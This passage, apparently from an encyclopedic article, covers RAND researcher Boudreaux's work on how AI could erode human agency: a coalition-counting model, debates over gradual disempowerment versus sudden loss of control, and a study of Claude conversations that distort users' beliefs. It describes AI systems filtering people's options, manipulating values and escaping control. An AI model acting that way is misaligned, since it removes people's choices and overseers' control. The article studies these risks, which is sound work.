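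Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher then at the University of Edinburgh who was not on the panel, drew a similar contrast in a paper that The Debrief discusses. She distinguishes "decisive" risk, an abrupt disaster caused by advanced AI, from "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms weaken society until a critical event brings an irreversible collapse. She sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative kind is less likely. Boudreaux considers the loss of agency itself the catastrophe, even without a final collapse.

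People who expect a sudden loss of control reply that slow harms leave time to notice mistakes, pass laws and withdraw bad systems. If an AI system far more capable than its makers escaped their control, there might be no second chance. Even a small probability of that could therefore deserve more attention than a larger probability of gradual decline. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that there is no evidence anyone could control such a system, and that developers should not build it without proof that they can. The concern has since spread within the industry. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reported warnings from researchers at Anthropic that rogue superintelligent AI could destroy humanity.

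Other RAND researchers, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, examined the sudden danger in 2025. One of them recounts in Scientific American that they tried to work out how AI could kill every human being, not just cause society to collapse. They were sceptical of forecasts that put the chance of extinction by 2100 at anywhere from 0 to 10 percent. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that the study leaves out loss of control, the main reason many prominent thinkers fear extinction. A commenter on the post answers that even a rogue AI would have limited tools, and that critics should name a method the study missed.

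That dispute has little bearing on Boudreaux's claim, which does not depend on there being a method of killing everyone. His better answer to the argument about second chances is that gradual harm may not be correctable either. A society notices its mistakes through its courts, legislatures and free press, which are among the institutions he expects AI to weaken. In the 2026 interview with RAND, he adds that the loss might feel like a convenience or a relief, in which case few people would try to reverse it.

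The comparison with climate change also exposes a weakness in his position. Scientists can measure atmospheric temperature and predict its near-term course with some confidence, but nobody has an equivalent measure of human agency. That makes it hard to tell a slow catastrophe from the ordinary discomfort of adapting to a new technology. Earlier generations also gave up skills to machines, often without regret.

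The slow and sudden dangers could reinforce each other, since a society that had already handed its power grids and military planning to AI would be less able to defend itself against a system that acted against it. Boudreaux and Yampolskiy differ on what to do. Yampolskiy would stop developers from building a superintelligent system until they could prove that it can be controlled. Boudreaux told the panel that he did not think there was "a technical fix alone". He wanted researchers to study how schools, employers and the criminal justice system use AI, and wanted communities to become resilient enough to deal with the consequences.

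## Human agency, AGI strategy and present roles, 2025 to 2026

When Boudreaux warned in 2024 of a "slow-moving catastrophe", there was no accepted way to measure the loss he feared. He and a colleague proposed one in April 2026. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) describes mathematically how the power to make a group's decisions could pass from people to AI. Human agency means people's capacity to set their own goals and act on them, alone or as a group, but the model deals only with groups.

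Alvin Moon is a mathematician who held a research post at the University of Copenhagen's centre for the mathematics of quantum theory before joining RAND. His other work includes a proposal to assess AI risk with indicators from theoretical ecology.

### Decisive coalitions

The model is based on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' preferences into a single decision. The theory's best-known result is Kenneth Arrow's proof that, with at least three options, no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless one member dictates the result. *Aggregation*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook, draws the general lesson that there is no perfect way to combine preferences.

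Moon and Boudreaux use the theory to ask who has the power to decide. A decisive coalition is a set of decision-makers who can settle the group's choice by agreeing, whatever the other members want. It is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. On a committee of five that decides by majority, any four members form a decisive coalition, but not a minimal one, because three are enough.

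The report proposes three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them. It also identifies three ways AI could reduce human agency. In "human disenfranchisement", fewer people take part in decisions. In "AI enfranchisement", AI systems gain decision-making power alongside people. In "agenda control", AI shapes which options reach the people who decide.

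A small committee can illustrate this, though the example is not Moon and Boudreaux's. If five people vote by majority, any three of them form a minimal coalition, so there are ten possible minimal coalitions. If two AI systems are then each given a vote, a majority becomes four out of seven, and there are 35 minimal coalitions. Only five of those are all human, while 20 contain one AI system and ten contain both. In general, if n members vote and q votes are needed to win, there are n!/(q!(n−q)!) minimal coalitions.

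| AI voters | Votes needed | Minimal coalitions | All human | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 of 7 | 35 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 of 9 | 126 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 of 11 | 462 | 0 | 1 |

All five people keep their votes throughout, but with two AI voters only one in seven minimal coalitions is all human, and with six the AI systems can outvote the people. The minimal coalition also grows from three members to six, which on its own might look like broader participation.

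Disenfranchisement, by contrast, reduces the number of voters needed to decide. If two of the original five people lose their votes to automation and no AI system gains one, any two of the remaining three can decide. Every coalition is still entirely human, so someone who looked only at composition would miss the change.

### Control of the options

Agenda control is harder to detect. Suppose the original five people have ten options, and an AI system cuts the list to two before they vote. There are still ten minimal coalitions of three, all of them human. But the people can no longer choose the other eight options, and they may not know those options existed. In his June 2026 interview with RAND, Boudreaux called this mechanism the most subtle of the three and "practically invisible".

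An analyst could correct the count by treating the shortlist as part of the decision, but only if they know about the filtering. For any of the ten original options to win, the AI system has to shortlist it and three people have to vote for it. Each minimal coalition then consists of three people and the AI, so none is all human.

An AI system could narrow people's options without a hostile aim. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) describes a simple simulation in which an AI suggests actions to a person and slightly changes how valuable each action is. The AI eventually removed every option except the one most likely to win approval. A second version, which penalised choices that reduced the person's future agency, kept the options open. The simulation is a toy example, so it does not show how often real systems behave this way.

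An AI system could also change what the five people want while they keep their votes and their ten options, so the counts would stay the same. Similarly, Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that manipulating a society's values could bias any AI system designed to follow them.

### The end state and whether it can be reversed

Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state for the erosion of agency, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Every member of that coalition can block any decision, and nobody outside it can influence the result. They suggest using this state as a reference point for estimating how far a society is from the point of no return.

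However, the number of coalitions alone does not identify a loss of human agency. If the five people on the committee require unanimity, they also have a single minimal coalition, made up of all five, yet this rule protects each person as much as any voting rule can. A human dictator also satisfies the definition, with a coalition of one. The end state therefore measures how concentrated power is, and only the coalition's membership shows whether AI holds that power.

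Boudreaux gave RAND three reasons why people might not be able to recover their agency: AI systems in control would have to choose to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI from so many institutions would be expensive and complicated.

The first reason follows from the model, because a coalition that decides everything also decides whether to change the rules. The other two depend on evidence about people and institutions. A 2026 economic model, summarised by MIT, gives some theoretical support to the worry about skills. In that model, very accurate AI gives people less reason to learn for themselves, and their learning maintains the community's shared knowledge. Modestly accurate AI can be beneficial overall, but the stock of knowledge can have a tipping point. This makes Boudreaux's concern plausible, though it does not show that any real society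 is near such a point.

### Looking for coalitions in real institutions

A legislature's voting rules are public, so anyone can work out its formal coalitions. In most organisations, the formal rules reveal less. For example, an official who approves every recommendation from a computer formally belongs to a decisive coalition, but the computer is effectively deciding alone.

Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI handles. He cares more about trends than any single measurement, since each decision to delegate may be sensible on its own. Override rates could fall because officials have stopped paying attention or because the AI has improved. An auditor could distinguish between these explanations by inserting known errors and checking whether anyone catches them.

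Counting the two AI voters on the seven-member committee as independent would also underestimate their influence if they run on the same model, because they would probably vote together. Their joint vote would then settle the outcome in 20 of the 32 ways the five people could vote. A single person would have the deciding vote in only eight of the 32 combinations of votes by the other four people and the AI pair.

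The result also depends on which decision the auditor examines. A bank might let software approve every loan while its directors set the lending policy and review it each year. People no longer make the individual decisions, but they still control the policy. It is hard to call this a loss of agency if the directors can understand the results and change the software, but it becomes one if they depend on the same software to judge whether the policy works.

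Moon and Boudreaux recommend developing "agency evaluations", because existing tests of AI cover its capabilities, its safety and whether it does what its developers intend, but not its effect on who makes decisions. They also recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in decisive coalitions for high-stakes areas such as democratic government, critical infrastructure and military operations, where Boudreaux had already worked on human responsibility. The minimum would depend on what each area needs for its decisions to be legitimate and reversible. They suggest that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency, could add the composition of coalitions to its measures of AI risk.

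The remaining recommendations are to track the composition of coalitions over time and to check whether organisations could restore human decision-making. This check is probably the most useful recommendation, because an organisation could carry it out by running for a week without its AI. A requirement for a minimum level of human participation is easier to evade. Every minimal coalition on the seven-member committee contains at least two people, so the committee would already satisfy a rule requiring one. An organisation could also satisfy the rule with an official who approves everything.

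Boudreaux told RAND that work had begun on "agency audits", which governments, companies or researchers could use when a new model comes out. Developers and others already check whether a model could contribute to a cyberattack or increase biological risks. An agency audit would have to examine both the model and the institution using it, because the same AI could give harmless advice in one office but control the shortlist in another.

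### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

The report is part of a wider debate about gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over society through many small transfers of decisions to AI. Jan Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term in 2025. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) summarises their scenario as one in which AI replaces people in work and economic decisions, fills culture with its own products, and runs a state that is effective but no longer democratic. Institutions would gradually stop serving human interests, without any AI system needing to seize power.

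Kulveit and colleagues explain why people might lose influence, and Moon and Boudreaux offer a way to measure the loss, but the measure does not fully match the explanation. For example, a government that no longer needed its citizens' labour might pay less attention to them even if they kept every vote. Counting coalitions in elections would not detect this change, although counting them within government departments might.

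Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that people in such scenarios are too passive. He examines the work of Kulveit and colleagues and that of Kasirzadeh, whose idea of accumulative risk resembles Boudreaux's view. He says both include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down. People who lose jobs or freedom organise, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters did when they demanded rules on AI in 2023. Political systems also differ, so the European Union, China and the United States may not follow the same path. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives.

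This is a good objection to any claim that disempowerment is inevitable. It is a weaker objection to the coalition metrics, which could record a successful revolt as easily as a decline. The textile workers could also see the machines that threatened them, but people cannot rebel against losing options they never knew they had. Jedlička himself accepts that the gradual scenario might unfold for a long time before unrest interrupts it.

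*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical essay, builds on the familiar point that slow harms leave time to respond. It argues that powerful AI could help people respond, so most of the work can wait. It adds that refusing to hand control to AI that shares human goals could be a grave mistake. Moon and Boudreaux's proposals partly fit this view, since a society that plans to respond later needs measurements to decide when. But waiting is a poor plan for anything that requires a baseline from before the change, such as a record of how often people overrode their software.

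### Evidence from AI conversations

Some evidence about individuals comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with the AI assistant Claude over about a week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at the time for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, or in which people handed over moral judgements or important personal decisions.

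Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The team estimates that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of these daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those on software development. Some people sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

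Most of these figures describe the potential for harm. The team found signs of actual harm less often. People appeared to have adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and to have taken actions at odds with their values in 0.018 percent. These are probably underestimates, since people may not return to tell a chatbot that they regret its advice. Another Claude model classified the conversations. More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels.

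Two further results are closer to Boudreaux's concerns. Moderate and severe cases became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, although the kinds of people giving feedback may have changed. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, which fits his suggestion that a loss of agency could feel like a convenience and is a reason not to rely on user satisfaction as a safeguard. However, the study looked at single conversations, so it cannot show whether groups are losing control of their decisions. Sharma and colleagues also do not count every lost skill as disempowerment, since someone who uses satellite navigation and forgets how to navigate by the stars can still go where they want.

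Boudreaux says AI has increased his agency in many ways, because he can now write apps and build simulations. He sets out his own ideas before he asks a model anything, since he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. This is a sensible precaution against agenda control, because he already has a list of options when the AI offers its own. He also treats convenience as a possible warning sign, and admits that he has not perfected the habit.

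### Common ground on AGI

Boudreaux also works on strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive work. He contributed to two 2025 reports listed in RAND's staff profile of Anton Shenk, one of his co-authors. One is about possible routes to AGI. The other, led by Welburn, is about social and economic policy as AI spreads, and Boudreaux is one of its 15 authors.

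In March 2026, a month before the formal model, Boudreaux and four co-authors published a paper on the politics of AGI, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026). They wrote it for policymakers, strategists and researchers who are preparing for AI that could transform society, and they want to turn a polarised argument into work on concrete plans. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has a similar aim. According to RAND's *Framing the Challenge*, the center tries to move the debate beyond disagreements about definitions.

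The lead author, Joel Predd, is a senior engineer at RAND. In *RAND's Joel Predd*, Faggella introduces him as a co-author of earlier RAND work on five national security problems that AGI could create. Matt Chessen, like Boudreaux, is a former US diplomat, and he led the State Department's AI strategy. He leads RAND initiatives on the geopolitics of AGI, according to his Lawfare contributor profile, *Matt Chessen*. The other authors are James Baker and Edward Geist, who was on the 2024 panel with Boudreaux.

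Predd and colleagues argue that to realise the benefits of AI, humanity needs an "ecosystem" in which people coexist with AI and keep meaningful agency. They argue that it also needs a global security architecture that keeps relations between competitors stable enough for anyone to build that ecosystem.

Human control and security agreements depend on each other. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive military advantage has a strong reason to automate quickly, even if its officials lose some control. Security agreements would be of little use if the people who signed them no longer made their countries' decisions. Governments would therefore have to establish both at once, which would be difficult in practice.

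Yuan (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, introduces a Chinese translation of the paper from a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai. Yuan identifies the paper's central ideas as agency and "optionality", or keeping future choices open. The translation's editors were most struck by the paper's claim that Washington and Beijing both want to keep the power to determine their own futures.

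That shared interest is plausible, and it resembles Boudreaux's 2019 argument that rivals can cooperate on dangers that threaten them both. But a government's freedom to act is different from its citizens' agency. A state could remain fully independent while using automation to exclude its citizens from public decisions. An agreement based on governments' interests would therefore protect only part of what the ecosystem is meant to preserve.

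### Present roles

As of June 2026 Boudreaux's title at RAND was policy researcher, and RAND described his research focus as "navigating the transition to transformative AI".

A Poynter profile lists him as a professor at the Pardee RAND Graduate School, now called the RAND School of Public Policy, where he taught a course called Ethics in Theory, Policy, and Practice. The profile predates the school's new name, so his teaching may have changed since.
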